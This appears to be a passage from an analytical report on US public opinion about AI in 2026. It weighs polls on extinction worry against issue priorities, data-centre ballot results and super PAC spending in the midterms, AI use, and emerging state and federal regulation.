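Few of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll were among the 6 per cent who put AI in their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2 per cent did both. The share who gave AI priority was therefore

among voters who thought extinction likely: (27 − 25) / 27 ≈ 7 per cent

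among all other voters: (6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5 per cent

Rounding could change either figure by a point or two, so there may be no difference. People who say AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly more likely than others to call AI a top issue. About two in three of the few voters who did prioritise AI did not think extinction was likely, and presumably were worried about jobs, data centres or other harms.

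Asking people for their top two issues is a demanding test of concern about AI, especially in a year like 2026. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported in late October that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and had never ranked higher. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that the economy also came first among voters' midterm issues in a Pew survey. In Gallup's polling, the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked at the top, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). A voter could be seriously worried about AI and still rank it below all of these.

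Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to decide many votes either. In April, *Punchbowl News* asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living was named by 93 per cent, and AI or data centres by 6 per cent (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The AI figure was almost the same for Democratic and Republican staff, at 7 and 5 per cent.

The autumn's polls seem to contradict one another. In an October NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3 per cent of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But in exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data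 centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor.

The results differ mostly because the polls asked different types of question. NBC and Cygnal asked which issue mattered most, whereas the exit polls asked people to rate data centres, and a voter can rate any number of issues as major. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, says voters object chiefly to the effect on electricity prices. A voter with that objection could consistently tell NBC that the cost of living was the top issue and tell an exit pollster that data centres were a major factor.

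The 3 per cent therefore understates how much data centres influenced voters, but neither figure measures the influence of worry about extinction or loss of control. The closest result is Cygnal's 1 per cent, which is about AI in general.

### What happened in the midterms

The clearest evidence comes from local ballots on data centres alone. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 contests held on 3 November; Reason counted 39 the day after the vote. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have made building easier. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments.

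The 40 wins out of 41 overstate how one-sided the country is, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a site and opponents have organised. But national polls found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, and the votes confirm that people meant it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these results.

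It is much harder to say whether AI changed who won office. Democrats took control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. PBS News (2026), in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. But President Trump was unpopular and prices were high, so Democrats might have won these races anyway.

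Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster. The 87 per cent share of boosters among the losers means little without the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, a random 15 would include 12 boosters on average, only one fewer than among the losers.

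Two other findings suggest that the issue moved few votes between the parties. CBS News reports that most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising also tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason argues that Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, so Democrats couldn't set themselves apart on the issue. Democrats may also have run these advertisements mostly where they were already struggling.

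Governor Greg Abbott of Texas became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, made a similar shift and won.

Democrats may have gained some trust on the local issue of AI data centres. Battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll preferred them to Republicans on the issue by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which campaigns on climate change, paid for the poll and publicised it, so the size of the lead needs confirmation from an independent poll. On AI in general, Democrats led by only two points in AP-NORC's September poll. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit from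 a convincing approach.

### What the industry's money bought

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of it came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. (It is a different organisation from the London polling company that ran Politico's survey.)

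Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight over a single Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together they spent some $23 million, nearly 30 per cent of all the industry's spending on the election. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who wanted AI regulated could reasonably choose either candidate, so the result doesn't show what voters thought about AI.

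After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records and found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that money spent on a safe seat reliably earns the goodwill of someone who will be in Congress.

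The biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to the Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, but so did many other Republicans. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending is good evidence that companies and investors expected lawmakers to regulate AI. It is weaker evidence about voters, since a candidate's defeat can't show that anyone objected to the money.

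### Protests, use and data centres

Few people have joined protests about advanced AI. About 300 marched in February 2026 in London, a city of about nine million. There was no sign of mass protest after the summer's break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation either. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety, a small group supporting restrictions stood outside City Hall with signs.

Worried people haven't stopped using AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026. The share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17 to 27 per cent, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that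 in the same March poll, 80 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 76 per cent said they could trust it hardly ever or only some of the time. According to Rutgers University, 48 per cent of daily users described themselves as worried in 2026, about the same as the 50 per cent of all Americans who did.

People who keep using chatbots may still be seriously worried about AI. Those who fear for their jobs may have a strong reason to learn the tool, and those who fear extinction would gain almost nothing by giving it up, since one customer's subscription makes no noticeable difference to how fast a company develops its next model.

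Opposition to data centres is far more widespread. Quinnipiac found in March that 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found about seven in ten did in May. According to Texas Scorecard, the most common reason people gave Quinnipiac was electricity costs (72 per cent), ahead of water use (64 per cent). These are ordinary local objections, and a warehouse or factory that used as much power and water might be almost as unpopular.

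Worry about AI may still add to the opposition to data centres. Buchanan heard people in focus groups call them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Persily considers the local objections reasonable, but thinks broader anxiety about AI also affects how people see the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about specific harms from AI than about a world that was "spinning faster" and slipping out of people's control.

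A pollster could test how much of the opposition is about AI by describing the same building to everyone, with the same power use, water use and number of jobs. A random half would be told that it would run AI, and the other half that it would store bank records. The difference in opposition between the two groups would be the part due to AI. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to count two-thirds of Americans as active opponents of AI development.

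### Why do so few people act on the worry?

Many people may not firmly believe what they tell pollsters about extinction. That would help explain why, in The Argument's poll, voters who said extinction was probable were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue. It would also help explain why the share of people who say AI could end humanity varies enormously with the wording of the question.

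People may also worry sincerely but see nothing useful to do. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had hardly changed since 2023. If this explanation is right, worried people should act once they have a direct way to do so, and those who think regulation would work should give AI a higher priority than equally worried people who don't. The local ballots fit the first prediction, because a vote against a data centre can stop it, but people voting to keep their electricity bills down would have produced the same result. Pollsters could test the second by asking the same people how worried they are, whether they think regulation would work and which issues matter most to them.

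Lakshya Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, suggest that AI won't become a salient issue until there is a crisis. In their view, a danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their own lives, and then opinion can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court ended it. If Jain and Yank-Jacobs are right, salience should rise suddenly after a visible harm, mostly among the people affected.

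Data centres fit that prediction well. Reason describes them as practically a non-issue in 2025, and a year later they were on 41 local ballots. Automation fits too, since the only two industries in which voters didn't oppose a ban were, according to Jain, those already most exposed to AI. The Hugging Face break-in fits less well. Despite the publicity, AI drove only 1 per cent of votes two months after the investigators' report. But nobody was hurt, and few voters would have noticed any effect on their lives, so the explanation could still hold if "visible" means a harm people experience themselves.

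An AI disaster would help to tell these explanations apart, provided that pollsters had questioned the same people beforehand. People who had called extinction likely should make AI a priority sooner than those who had called it unlikely if they meant what they said, but no sooner if their answers were shallow.

The explanation that people hold their beliefs shallowly has the best support so far on extinction. That support comes from a comparison within The Argument's poll, which is the only direct evidence of what difference the belief makes to people who hold it. It is a single poll, taken before most of the year's warnings. The explanation fits data centres poorly, because people voted on them as they had told pollsters they would.

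### How governments have responded

Governments have begun to propose and pass measures like those the public says it wants. On 4 December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier AI models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the strictest on releases, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. States have moved faster. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international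 "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Campaigners cite public opinion to lawmakers. In an April memo, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) told them that anyone aligned with AI and the big technology companies was "on the wrong side of public opinion". Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted that a survey of battleground voters would put more pressure on Congress to act. There is less evidence that polls persuaded lawmakers. Mamo saw Abbott's and Shapiro's growing scepticism about data centres as a response to public resistance, but acknowledged that he hadn't seen their internal polling.
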